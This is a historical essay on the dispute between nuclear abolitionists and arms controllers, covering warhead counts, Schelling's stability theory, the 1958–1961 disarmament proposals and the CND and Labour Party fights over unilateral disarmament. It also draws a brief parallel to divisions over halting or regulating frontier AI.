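# Abolition and arms control as rival goals of the movement against nuclear weapons, and the parallel split over frontier AI

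## The two goals and the terms of the dispute

Since about 1960, opponents of the nuclear arms race have disagreed over what to ask of governments. Abolitionists want to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Arms controllers expect the weapons to stay for a long time, perhaps for good, and want to make them less dangerous in the meantime. They want weapons that are harder to fire by mistake, less tempting to fire first, and cheaper to keep. The two groups often back the same treaty, but abolitionists object that managing the weapons makes them acceptable, and arms controllers object that holding out for zero gives up improvements that governments might grant.

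### The weapons themselves

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, estimates that these states held about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042 and China 620. France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had 1,105 between them.

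| Date | Warheads in the world | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20,300 | Stockpiled warheads |
| 1986 (the peak) | about 70,300 | Usable and retired warheads |
| January 2010 | about 22,600 | Usable and retired warheads, 7,560 of them deployed |
| January 2026 | about 12,187 | 9,745 usable warheads and about 2,440 retired ones |

The 1960 total comprised 18,638 American warheads, 1,605 Soviet and 42 British. The peak figure comes from the Federation's count, and *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) also gives more than 70,000 for the mid-1980s. The 2010 estimate comes from Kile, Fedchenko and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

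All of these figures are estimates, and a number like 12,187 looks more exact than it is, since most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives the same total, but it is not an independent check because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both counts.

A usable warhead is in military custody and available for a missile, aircraft, ship or submarine, whether it is on a launcher or in a storage bunker. A retired warhead has left military service but is still largely intact and awaiting dismantlement. According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, the United States had about 5,000 usable warheads and 3,500 retired ones in January 2011, and Russia had about 8,000 and 3,000, so a third of their combined warheads were already out of service.

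The two numbers have recently moved in opposite directions. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the usable stockpile was roughly 130 warheads larger in January 2026 than a year before, though part of that increase comes from a new assessment of Russian forces. Accurate figures can therefore support a claim of either progress or a build-up, depending on which number is quoted. Comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s is even riskier, and Kristensen and colleagues warn against it because present-day forces are vastly more capable.

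### What the words mean

Abolition is the elimination of all nuclear weapons everywhere, as a goal that its supporters intend to reach and don't merely profess. The definition includes intent because policy elites paid lip service to disarmament while routinely opposing the campaigns for it, as Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, recalls in the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a volume of debate on the subject. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled all of them in the early 1990s. Abolition would mean that the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons did the same and that nobody else acquired any.

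General and complete disarmament goes much further, eliminating all national armed forces and weapons except those needed for policing. It was the official goal of both the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and would have required them to scrap their tanks and warships as well as their nuclear weapons.

The word "disarmament" is vaguer than either term. Burns's *Arms Control and Disarmament* traces the word's wide use to the years around the 1899 Hague peace conference, when it covered every effort to limit, reduce or control weapons. The United Nations still uses it for anything from a small confidence-building step to the end of all armies, so a politician who promises disarmament could mean any of these.

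Arms controllers start from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. On this theory, Soviet leaders did not attack American cities because the United States could have destroyed Moscow in reply. An enemy who could destroy the retaliatory weapons in a surprise attack would have little to fear, so it is important to have a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive a first attack and retaliate. Britain, for example, keeps a missile submarine on patrol at all times, so that an attacker who destroyed every British base would still face the submarine's missiles.

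If both sides have such forces, they may reach strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Two countries that keep their missiles in hidden submarines come close to it. If they instead keep accurate missiles at known sites on land, each could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, so each knows it may have to use its own or lose them.

This way of thinking has a consequence that *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on what states want from limiting weapons, calls paradoxical. Missiles that threaten the other side's cities count as defensive because they make an attack pointless, while a shield that could stop incoming missiles counts as destabilising because a country behind it might think it could strike first and escape retaliation. Arms controllers accept this as a consequence of living with two hostile nuclear powers, but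 someone who thinks it wrong to own the weapons at all will find it hard to accept.

Arms control is cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, whether or not anyone gives up weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles, but did not require either country to scrap any warheads.

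*The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article that helped frame the idea, grants that the level of armament might not fall. Michael Krepon, who spent much of his career on the subject, gathered other definitions from those years in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). The best known, by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, treats arms control as an expansion of military strategy, based on the interest that even enemies share in avoiding a war neither wants. Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state, held that responsible measures must determine "not how to eliminate retaliatory forces but how to maintain an equilibrium between them". Donald Brennan, who edited a 1961 collection on arms control, in effect proposed judging measures by whether they remove more danger than they add.

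Freedman says that supporters of "arms control" chose the term to contrast with disarmament. According to Burns, the academic specialists who adopted it in the 1950s thought "disarmament" was imprecise and raised utopian hopes. Those who wanted literal disarmament dismissed arms control as an illusion.

An abolitionist and an arms controller will therefore read the table of arsenals differently. The abolitionist looks at how far the totals are from zero. The totals omit most of what matters to the arms controller, such as how easily an enemy could destroy the weapons and how quickly their owner would have to decide to fire them. An arms controller might well prefer a thousand warheads hidden at sea to a hundred in exposed silos.

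### Three disagreements that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer, whether partial agreements lead towards such a world or make the existing arsenals acceptable, and whether a movement should work for what it can get or for what it wants. An answer to one does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did.

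Whether a world without the weapons would be safer depends a good deal on why wars start, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* sorts the rival theories usefully. Some people blame arms industries, armed forces and the habits of thought that these spread. For them, getting rid of weapons weakens the very groups that push countries into war. Others blame particular weapons, the kind that reward whoever shoots first, and would restrict those while keeping the forces that deter. A third school blames aggressive states, and wants agreements that leave the peaceful ones stronger. (Governments often negotiate with this last purpose in mind, which is worth remembering when a treaty disappoints abolitionists and arms controllers alike.)

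Each theory has its critics. Military industries may result from political quarrels rather than cause them, in which case the quarrels have to end first. Weapons may not divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising ones. And if nuclear weapons alone have made a great-power war unthinkable, fine adjustments to the arsenals hardly matter.

The historical record doesn't settle the dispute. Disarmament talks between the world wars failed to prevent the second, and the superpowers avoided war with each other through four decades of heavy armament. Supporters of disarmament answer that the interwar talks never went far enough, and that the movement against nuclear weapons helped restrain and then end the Cold War rivalry. The long peace is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, there would still have been about a 45 percent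 chance of eighty years without one (0.99 to the 80th power), so decades of peace would be unsurprising even if deterrence were dangerously unreliable.

The dispute about partial agreements is about how treaties affect politics. Abolitionists argue that regulating a dangerous thing makes its continued existence acceptable, which can be called the legitimation argument. *Why Arms Control Is the Enemy of Nuclear Disarmament* (Falk, 2016) makes a strong version of it. In its account, arms controllers want to stabilise "nuclearism" and keep the weapons as a last resort, while disarmers want to eliminate them reliably and permanently. If that is right, a successful arms control treaty can be a defeat for abolition.

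People who want disarmament often praise the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 for eliminating a whole category of weapons, although it covered only two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They see it as a first step toward disarmament. Arms controllers who care mainly about stability tend to see a good treaty as a permanent fix for a technical danger, and would regard reopening it as a mistake.

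Historical evidence is more useful for this dispute than for the one about a world that has never existed. One can check whether governments and campaigners pressed for the next treaty after winning one, whether the public lost interest, and whether funding for new weapons fell or rose. It is also possible, though neither side likes the idea much, that a treaty makes little difference either way and that arsenals grow and shrink for other reasons.

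The remaining question is whether aiming for abolition helps or hinders more limited measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a research institute in Washington, published a survey of expert opinions from its debate on abolition. Several experts, including Frank Miller and Scott Sagan, worried that such a distant goal draws attention away from practical work like keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists and additional states, and reducing the risk that current nuclear states will use theirs. Jonathan Schell, a writer and long-standing abolitionist, argued instead that without abolition as a clear goal, the world will never find the political will to push states beyond half-measures.

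Both are claims about what motivates people, and both could be true of different people. Sagan and James Doyle, another of the worried experts, themselves thought that talk of abolition can help to motivate near-term steps. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Is Exploring Abolition a Distraction or a Necessity*, reach much the same conclusion: thinking about abolition is highly speculative, but keeping it in mind while dealing with present dangers does more good than harm. This seems sensible for experts, who can work on both, but it is less help to a campaign that has to choose its public message.

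People can combine these answers freely. Someone can consistently favour abolition as the end and arms control as the means, and spend a lifetime working for modest treaties. Falk also wants abolition but rejects arms control as the way to reach it. Kissinger, in 1961, wanted arms control agreements for the sake of the balance itself. Someone else might think a world without nuclear weapons would be safer but is out of reach, and so make no effort to demand it. A believer in deterrence could even accept the legitimation argument, that treaties make nuclear weapons respectable, and see it as one more reason to sign them. Someone's support for a treaty, or opposition to it, is therefore weak evidence of what they ultimately want.

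People who want to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are now divided in a similar way. Some want to stop development, either for a set period or until stated conditions are met, and some of these want a ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Others expect development to continue and want rules that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, first in the companies' own policies and then gradually in law. As in the nuclear movement, the first group complains that safety rules make a reckless race look responsible, and the second that calling for a halt no government will order wastes the movement's influence. But the abolitionists of 1960 faced about 20,000 existing warheads, whereas the opponents of superintelligence want to stop it before anyone builds it.

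## How arms control was devised as an alternative to complete disarmament, 1958–1961

By the time arms control acquired its theory, around 1960, both superpowers had officially committed themselves to the far more drastic goal of complete disarmament. The United States had first offered to give up nuclear weapons in June 1946, when it was the only country that had them. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no great power could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would dispose of its bombs. Andrei Gromyko, representing the Soviet Union, wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, discuss inspection afterwards, and keep the veto. The commission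 approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet government reasonably saw it as a demand to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage.

On 18 September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, went much further and proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states disarm completely within four years. They would first cut their conventional forces, then disband the rest and close all foreign bases, and finally destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles. Two months later the Assembly endorsed general and complete disarmament in a resolution that all 82 member states sponsored.

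Two years after the speech, on 20 September 1961, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, published a joint statement of principles. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, and would supply troops to a UN peace force. They would disarm in stages, each with a time limit, under an inspectorate that no government could veto, and no stage was to give any state a military advantage. McCloy also wanted inspectors to check the weapons each state kept, as well as those it destroyed. Zorin called that espionage, so they left it out of the statement and argued about it in letters. This was a large omission, because inspectors who see only the destruction of weapons cannot tell how many remain.

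Neither government was working towards any of this. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing less than three weeks before the statement, and the Kennedy administration was speeding up its missile programmes. Michael Krepon, himself a defender of arms control, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that each government deliberately ordered the steps of its disarmament plan so that the other would reject it. Soviet plans called for closing American bases abroad before full inspection began, while Western governments wanted inspectors in place before they gave up much. Each side was therefore asking the other to give up its main advantage first. The United States would have lost its ring of bases around the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union, which had less than a tenth as many warheads, would have lost the secrecy that hid how far behind it was.

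Each side could safely endorse complete disarmament as long as the other was sure to refuse the terms, while openly rejecting it would have looked bad to the many nonaligned governments. Khrushchev may have meant some of what he said. In January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million men in the Soviet armed forces without waiting for a treaty, and he did not suspend it until the Berlin crisis of 1961. But he thought missiles had made a large army unnecessary, so the cut was little evidence that he would give up the missiles too.

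### The fear of surprise attack

While diplomats exchanged these plans, American strategists worried that a war could start without either side intending it. The historian of science Benjamin Wilson (2019) reports in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that by October 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, so that a Soviet attack would not catch them on the ground. Bombers on such short notice could also take off by mistake, so the plan was for them to turn back at a set point unless they received a further order. In April 1958 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, seized on a press report that American bombers had already taken off after meteorites and birds appeared on radar screens. He said that if Soviet bombers took off at the same moment and the two fleets met over the Arctic, each side would conclude that war had begun.

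Thomas Schelling, an economist then on sabbatical in London, turned this fear into a model in a 1958 paper for the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's think tank. He imagined two adversaries who both want peace but are each tempted to strike because the other might be. According to Wilson, Schelling borrowed the method from his training in Keynesian economics, where he had studied whether a shock to national income fades or grows.

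In a simplified version, suppose a false alarm raises the chance that country A will strike by 10 percentage points, and any rise in one country's chance of striking raises the other's by half as much. B's chance goes up by 5 points, A's by another 2.5 and B's by another 1.25, and the chances level off with A about 13 points higher than before and B about 7. If each rise is instead 1.2 times the one before, the rises keep growing, and a false alarm caused by a flock of birds can lead to war. Putting the weapons where they can survive an attack makes each country's response smaller, because a country that could still retaliate after an attack has less reason to strike first.

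### Schelling's essay of 1960

In the autumn of 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of its journal *Daedalus*. Gerald Holton, who edited it, thought that nobody could have put together such a collection even a year earlier. The clearest statement of what was new is Schelling's contribution, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal reprinted as Schelling (2005). It begins from the premise that military technology is itself a main cause of the danger. The latest weapons gave an advantage to whoever started a war and left only minutes to decide. They made the real political quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union much more likely to end in war.

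The two enemies therefore share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes nuclear war more likely and both would lose such a war. A country might sensibly give up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack to take the same ability from its rival. This doesn't require trust, and Schelling thought the two sides might bargain better if they admitted how little they trusted each other. He gave the example of ancient despots, who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

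If fear of retaliation keeps the peace, then retaliatory forces should be improved rather than eliminated, which is where the argument broke with disarmament. Both sides should want those forces to be safer from attack, less prone to accidents, and able to wait before firing. Schelling openly accepted that, by this logic, weapons fit only for destroying cities were the better kind to own. He even asked whether strategists should welcome radioactive fallout, which punishes an attacker but is of little use in a first strike.

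After that, you can learn little from the number of weapons. Governments might need to negotiate for fewer arms, different arms or more of them, and an agreement expected to save money could cost money instead. A country that moved its missiles to submarines and built better communications might spend more and still leave its enemy safer. Information alone could help limit the number of missiles. Suppose each side feels secure as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, they can stop at a modest level, but if neither knows, each has to keep building in case it has fallen behind.

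Schelling doubted that treaties were the best way to get there. He pointed to restraints that already existed without one: unwritten traffic rules for bombers on patrol, and a pause in nuclear testing that had begun in late 1958 and that each side kept up because the other did. (He also had some sly advice for diplomats. If they had to contradict real American policy in formal disarmament talks, they should make their insincerity obvious, so that the Russians would look elsewhere for the real message.)

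Two of his admissions matter for the later dispute. He noted that people usually defended limited measures as steps towards disarmament, but said measures against surprise attack were hard to describe that way because their purpose was to preserve a nuclear striking force. Abolitionists have since made the same point as an accusation. He also conceded that judging a weapon good or bad took so much technical analysis that experts would disagree, the public would struggle to follow, and the answer might change within a year. For example, a satellite that gave warning of an attack could turn out to be good for choosing targets as well.

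### Why the type of weapon mattered

Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it with probability 0.8. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys about 80 enemy missiles. The victim has about 20 left and the attacker has none. Firing fewer doesn't help, because each missile fired destroys only 0.8 of an enemy missile on average.

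If every missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles have 200 between them, enough to aim two at every silo. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving both, so about 4 enemy missiles remain against the attacker's 80.

| Each side has | Attacker fires | Victim has left | Attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with one warhead each | 100 | about 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 1,000 | about 200 | 0 |
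| 100 missiles with ten warheads each | 20 | about 4 | 80 |
| 50 missiles with ten warheads each | 10 | about 2 | 40 |

Striking first disarms the attacker when both countries have a thousand single-warhead missiles, but it disarms the victim when both have a hundred ten-warhead missiles, even though the number of warheads is the same. Halving a force of ten-warhead missiles leaves the temptation to strike first unchanged. An arms controller would therefore prefer a treaty that let both countries replace 100 ten-warhead missiles with 300 single-warhead ones to a treaty that halved the ten-warhead missiles, though this preference would be hard to explain to peace activists.

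This calculation overstates the attacker's chances. It assumes that the two warheads aimed at each silo fail independently, although a fault in the guidance system could make both miss, and that the victim doesn't launch its missiles before they are hit. Four surviving missiles with ten warheads each could also destroy forty cities, so no government would think the attack worthwhile in calm times. The danger arises in a crisis, when a government that believes war is unavoidable has to choose between facing 4 missiles and facing 100, and knows that its enemy is making the same calculation.

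No missile in 1960 carried several separately aimed warheads; the United States first deployed one in 1970. But airfields already posed the same problem, since one bomb could destroy dozens of parked bombers.

### Three aims and no final goal

Schelling and Morton Halperin, a younger colleague at Harvard, set out the new thinking in a short 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. It gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of a war if one happens. As Arms Control Wonk points out, the book named no end state. People could not unlearn how to make the weapons, so controlling that ability would be a permanent task. Because the book treated arms control as part of military strategy, the idea was much easier to sell to a defence ministry than disarmament had been. Incoming members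 of the Kennedy administration had copies within weeks of the inauguration, according to the historian Francis Gavin in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026).

The third aim is the hardest for an abolitionist to accept, because it involves planning how to fight a nuclear war with restraint. Schelling thought it irresponsible not to plan for this, because if a war began by mistake, the two governments would need a way to stop it before they ran out of weapons.

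Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London, reached similar conclusions in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), but started more from politics and history than from weapons. He defined arms control as restraint that states exercise together over their armaments policies, whether in the quantity of weapons, their character, or their deployment and use. Bull thought that states arm mostly because they are in conflict, so no scheme for removing weapons could replace a political settlement. He also thought that complete disarmament in the literal sense was impossible, because any society that can organise people and make tools can organise violence. This objection is stronger than the usual one about cheating, because even if every state complied, some would be better placed than others to rearm.

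### The disarmers' replies

Bull knew the case for complete disarmament well, because he had worked as a research assistant to its leading British advocate, Philip Noel-Baker. Noel-Baker, a Labour politician who had been at the disarmament conferences between the wars, published *The Arms Race* in 1958 and won the Nobel Peace Prize the following year. He wanted one treaty covering all the armed services and all types of weapon, with thorough inspection. He thought small agreements were harder to reach than a large one, because each would leave somebody at a disadvantage.

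Noel-Baker also denied that governments had tried disarmament and found it impossible. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of what Western negotiators were asking for, including their ceilings on troop numbers, but that September the United States put all its earlier proposals on hold. He considered this a lost opportunity. Others suspected that Moscow had agreed only because it expected the West to back away. The Soviet Union also acknowledged in its proposal that a government could hide bombs where no inspector would find them, a problem that a comprehensive treaty does not solve.

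Noel-Baker had unexpected support from Schelling for a large package. Schelling accepted that the more measures an agreement contains, the more their biases cancel out. He also accepted that analysts who separated schemes into parts to see which were stabilising might leave negotiators with measures too one-sided to trade. This is a real weakness in the case for modest steps, though Schelling didn't develop the point very far.

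Erich Fromm, a psychoanalyst and social critic, argued for unilateral disarmament in the same issue of Daedalus. Readers have often overlooked his more limited, practical proposal, which was for the United States to take small steps on its own, such as stopping nuclear tests or evacuating a military base, announce them in advance, and see whether the Soviet Union responded. He took this idea from the psychologist Charles Osgood. It closely resembles the unwritten restraint that Schelling described a hundred pages earlier, and both Fromm and Schelling mentioned nuclear testing. But Osgood wanted each step to put the side taking it at a clear but bearable military disadvantage, because that would make it convincing, whereas Schelling looked for steps that a general could approve of. Fromm also expected the steps to lead to complete disarmament, while Schelling expected them to lead to safer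 arsenals.

Fromm then defended complete unilateral disarmament, while granting that neither superpower would accept it soon. He expected deterrence to fail sooner or later. Even if it held, he thought, people who spent decades threatened with extermination and planning the extermination of others would grow callous and lose the freedom that the weapons were supposed to protect. He believed that fear of the other was the main thing that could drive either country to attack, so a country that disarmed would remove the main cause of war. He regarded the Soviet Union as a conservative state run by sane people, with little to gain by conquering Western Europe, where it would have to turn machine guns on the workers it claimed to represent. He admitted that it might well use its advantage to expand in Asia and Africa, but doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war to prevent that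 anyway.

Fromm's sharpest point was that strategists kept asking what the Russians could do instead of what they were likely to do. He compared this habit to paranoia, which persists because nobody can prove that the feared plot is impossible. This is a good criticism of worst-case planning, but his own proposal needed more than a favourable guess about the Soviet leaders of 1960. If he was wrong about them or their successors, a disarmed country could not quickly correct the mistake.

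Schelling conceded that stabilised deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful disarmed world. But he thought it was a double standard to call peace impossible in an armed world but achievable in a disarmed one, because institutions strong enough to disarm the world and keep it disarmed might also be strong enough to prevent war between armed states. He also thought an arms race that restarted from a low level could be more violent, since a small lead would matter more. Decades later, he developed this doubt about eliminating nuclear weapons.

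### Whose interests "stability" served

Wilson has spent years disputing both parts of the flattering history that was long standard, in which independent scientists and scholars worked out what the logic of nuclear weapons required and then used it to restrain the military. He makes the case most fully in *Strange Stability* (Wilson 2025) and summarised it for Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*. He says strategists used "stability" flexibly and sometimes inconsistently to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. In his account, the leading arms controllers represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, and always recommended more research and development. Disarmament threatened that work, he argues, and they put great effort into arguing that it was unverifiable, utopian and destabilising.

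The evidence on the idea's origins is strong. Wilson interviewed Schelling, who died in 2016, and used the papers of Albert Wohlstetter, RAND's best-known analyst of bomber bases. Wohlstetter's group recommended better protection for American bombers in a September 1956 report, two years before Schelling's model, and Wohlstetter took up the word "stability" later. In an extract from the book, Wilson adds that the term "deterrence" came from criminology, through lawyers who moved into nuclear policy.

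Wilson's evidence about the money comes from private letters and financial records. Nathan Matias, a scientist who studies technology policy, highlights a story from the book in a review essay also titled *Strange Stability* (Matias (2026)). In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* against missile defences, which made them look like whistleblowers. According to Wilson, their first draft supported the defences, the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing them, and both men held contracts with weapons makers at the time.

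Reviewers have mostly welcomed *Strange Stability*. A short notice in Publishers Weekly called the book eye-opening and stressed the scientists' financial stake in the arms race. Matias reads the book as a warning for the debate over AI, where he suspects insiders can do with "safety" and "alignment" what their predecessors did with "stability". He also cites Commander Michael Axel, who observed in a review for the U.S. Naval Institute that policymakers must rely on experts' forecasts because nuclear weapons are so rarely used that there is little experience to draw on. This reliance would give the experts influence even if no contractor had ever paid them.

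Looking back in 2013, Schelling called the policies that followed from arms control "sensible, simple, and effective". Gavin thinks the idea arguably supplied the intellectual framework for the superpower treaties of 1972, though he is also critical of it. In July 1961, the year *Strategy and Arms Control* appeared, Schelling sent Kennedy a memo on the Berlin crisis, advising that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to frighten the Soviet leaders by raising the risk of general war. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later called this a mug's game, since the other side could answer three weapons with six until somebody decided to strike first in earnest. Schelling, a theorist of stability, was recommending deliberate instability as a bargaining tool, which fits Wilson's complaint about inconsistency fairly well but has nothing to do with contracts.

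Wilson's history doesn't refute the theory, because someone can adopt an idea late and for money and still be right, and the silo arithmetic doesn't depend on who funded it. The conflicts of interest matter more for judgements that arithmetic can't settle, such as whether a new missile is stabilising or how much research is prudent. Schelling had warned in 1960 that there would be many such judgements. Prominent arms controllers opposed a missile defence system that contractors wanted to build, which might seem to count against Wilson's account. Wilson answers that they favoured development without deployment, so research funding continued.

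He is less convincing if he means that these experts prevented disarmament. American contractors had no part in Gromyko's objections to Baruch's plan or Zorin's refusal to let inspectors count the remaining weapons, and the two governments were sabotaging each other's disarmament plans before most arms controllers had published anything. The experts' influence on what Americans thought worth discussing is easier to see. Jerome Wiesner, a presidential science adviser, wrote in his introduction to the Daedalus issue that nearly all its contributors had worked closely with the government, and offered this as a reason to trust them. Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament, which the editor had asked him to write, took up fourteen of the issue's roughly four hundred pages.

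## Unilateral disarmament in British politics, 1958–1989

Fromm's proposal that the United States disarm on its own never came close to becoming government policy. But in Britain, a mass movement twice persuaded the Labour Party, one of the two parties that could realistically win office, to renounce nuclear weapons unilaterally.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began with a large public meeting in London in February 1958. That Easter, thousands of people marched from London to Aldermaston, where Britain designed its nuclear bombs. CND says in its history that it always wanted worldwide abolition too, but that negotiations between governments were clearly making no progress, so Britain should give up its nuclear weapons first, whatever other countries did.

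For British disarmament to lead to wider disarmament, CND had to win over the Labour Party, Labour had to win an election, its ministers had to keep the party's promise, and the superpowers had to respond. Even if each step had a 50 percent chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole plan would have had about a 6 percent chance. Britain held only about 0.2 percent of the world's warheads in 1960, so any large reduction in the world's arsenals depended almost entirely on what other countries did next. Some supporters wanted Britain to disarm regardless, because they thought it wrong to own such weapons at all or hoped that Britain would be less of a target without them.

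### Whether anyone would have followed

CND's thinkers wanted British disarmament to do more than set an example. Stuart Hall, a cultural theorist and CND activist, called unilateralism a political act in a magazine article that the New Statesman later reprinted (Hall, 1963, *From the NS archive*). After giving up its bomb, Britain would press both blocs to pull their forces back in central Europe and sign a first disarmament treaty. Hall therefore wasn't satisfied when Harold Wilson, the new Labour leader, opposed an independent British bomb that year. Wilson wanted to tidy up NATO, the Western alliance, and leave nuclear weapons to the Americans, which would have done nothing about the Cold War itself.

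Opponents asked which other countries would follow if Britain disarmed. John Major, a Conservative MP and later prime minister, said in a November 1981 speech that the Soviet Union, China and France would all keep their weapons (Major 1981, *Mr Major's Speech on Nuclear Disarmament*). He also thought CND was doing active harm, because Soviet leaders about to enter talks with the United States might give up nothing themselves and wait for Western protesters to win them concessions. This worry is reasonable for American missiles in Europe but weaker for Britain's own weapons, which were too few for their removal to impress Moscow and so too few to be much use in negotiations.

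The closest thing to a Soviet response came from Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union in 1984 and early 1985. According to The Spectator (1988), Labour could point to his promise to match the scrapping of Britain's Polaris missiles one for one. Britain had only 64 of them, on four submarines, so keeping the promise would have reduced the Soviet arsenal only slightly. Denis Healey, a former Labour defence secretary, noted that Chernenko had offered to give up SS-20s, medium-range missiles that the superpowers had since agreed to scrap anyway.

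In *Pro-nuclear propaganda in 1983*, the veteran peace campaigner Rebecca Johnson (2013) defends going first. She points out that Mikhail Gorbachev broke the deadlock of the 1980s by taking the initiative himself, and that Major's own government later scrapped British tactical nuclear weapons without negotiating. Both examples count against the view that unilateral steps are always foolish. But Gorbachev led a superpower and still had much to bargain with after each concession, and Major acted after Washington and Moscow had announced similar cuts. Neither case is much help in judging whether a middling power can get larger ones to follow by disarming completely. South Africa did disarm completely, and no other nuclear-armed state copied it, but it dismantled its bombs in secret and could hardly have inspired anyone until it announced this in 1993.

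### Scarborough and the campaign to reverse it

Labour's annual conference formally set party policy, and trade unions cast most of its votes. Each union voted as a block on behalf of members who mostly took no part. CND could therefore win without converting millions of people. Brivati (1992), in *The Campaign for Democratic Socialism 1960-1964*, reports that Frank Cousins, who led the transport workers, cast their million votes for unilateralism in 1960 without a mandate from his union. The railwaymen committed their 272,000 votes by 39 to 38.

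The conference met at Scarborough that October. It passed the transport workers' motion by 43,000 votes and a more plainly unilateralist one from the engineers by 407,000, and rejected the leadership's defence policy by 297,000. If one railwayman had changed his mind, 272,000 votes would have switched sides, and that swing of 544,000 would have reversed all three results.

In early 1960, polls put public support for CND at 33 percent, and at 41 percent among Labour voters. But the vote at Scarborough was a poor measure of that support, and the party's leader had good reason to think he could overturn the result.

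The two sides were also closer on the British bomb than their dispute suggests. In the spring the Conservative government had cancelled Blue Streak, the missile meant to carry the bomb in future, and Labour's leaders came to Scarborough with a policy that accepted the end of Britain as an independent nuclear power. But they would not accept leaving NATO, or a NATO without nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union had them. Hugh Gaitskell, the party leader, argued that a unilateralist on principle had to become a neutralist as well, because it made no sense to call nuclear weapons intolerable and then rely on American ones for protection. Some of CND's supporters agreed and wanted to leave the alliance, while others preferred not to discuss it.

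Philip Noel-Baker, who had recently won the Nobel Peace Prize, spoke against the unilateralists and for disarmament by treaty. Three months later he complained in a letter that he had never been able to get Gaitskell seriously interested in disarmament of any kind. Michael Foot, a left-wing journalist and a founder of CND, told the delegates that they were deciding human destiny. Cousins argued that a party that had lost three elections in a row might do better with a new policy. Labour would test that idea in the 1983 election.

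Gaitskell knew he was going to lose. He ended his speech by promising that he and others would "fight and fight and fight again" to bring the party back to sanity. The speech won over many delegates who were free to choose how to vote, and the majorities against him were only about a third as large as forecast.

Gaitskell's supporters had been organising in secret since the spring. A few weeks after the 1960 Labour conference they launched the Campaign for Democratic Socialism, which they presented as a spontaneous movement of ordinary members. Bill Rodgers, who ran it, found sympathetic delegates in many unions, sent them a leaflet called *Ten Points on Defence*, and wrote speeches for them. In one speech he drafted for transport workers, the speaker tells his colleagues that nobody has ever told him what to think. When the party's executive asked whether the campaign was approaching union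 branches, Rodgers denied it.

The shopworkers, engineers and railwaymen all changed sides, and at Blackpool in October 1961 the leadership won by about 4.5 million votes to fewer than 1.8 million. Brivati, who used the campaign's files and interviewed its organisers, considers the campaign significant in some key unions but never decisive. Gaitskell's leadership and a general wish for unity also contributed to the change. By one estimate, local Labour parties backed the official policy by 65 percent in 1960 and 60 percent in 1961, so the unions decided the result both times.

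CND had meanwhile split over tactics. In the autumn of 1960 the philosopher Bertrand Russell helped to set up the Committee of 100, which planned mass lawbreaking. In February 1961 about 4,000 people sat down outside the Ministry of Defence, and that September police arrested 1,300 in Trafalgar Square and 350 at Holy Loch, the Scottish base for American Polaris submarines. Many CND members supported the committee, but some of CND's leaders refused to be involved in illegal protest. Both sides had a case, since relying on Labour meant worrying about alarming voters, but people who thought war might come within a few years could not wait for an election. After Blackpool, disarmament through Parliament looked likely to take even longer.

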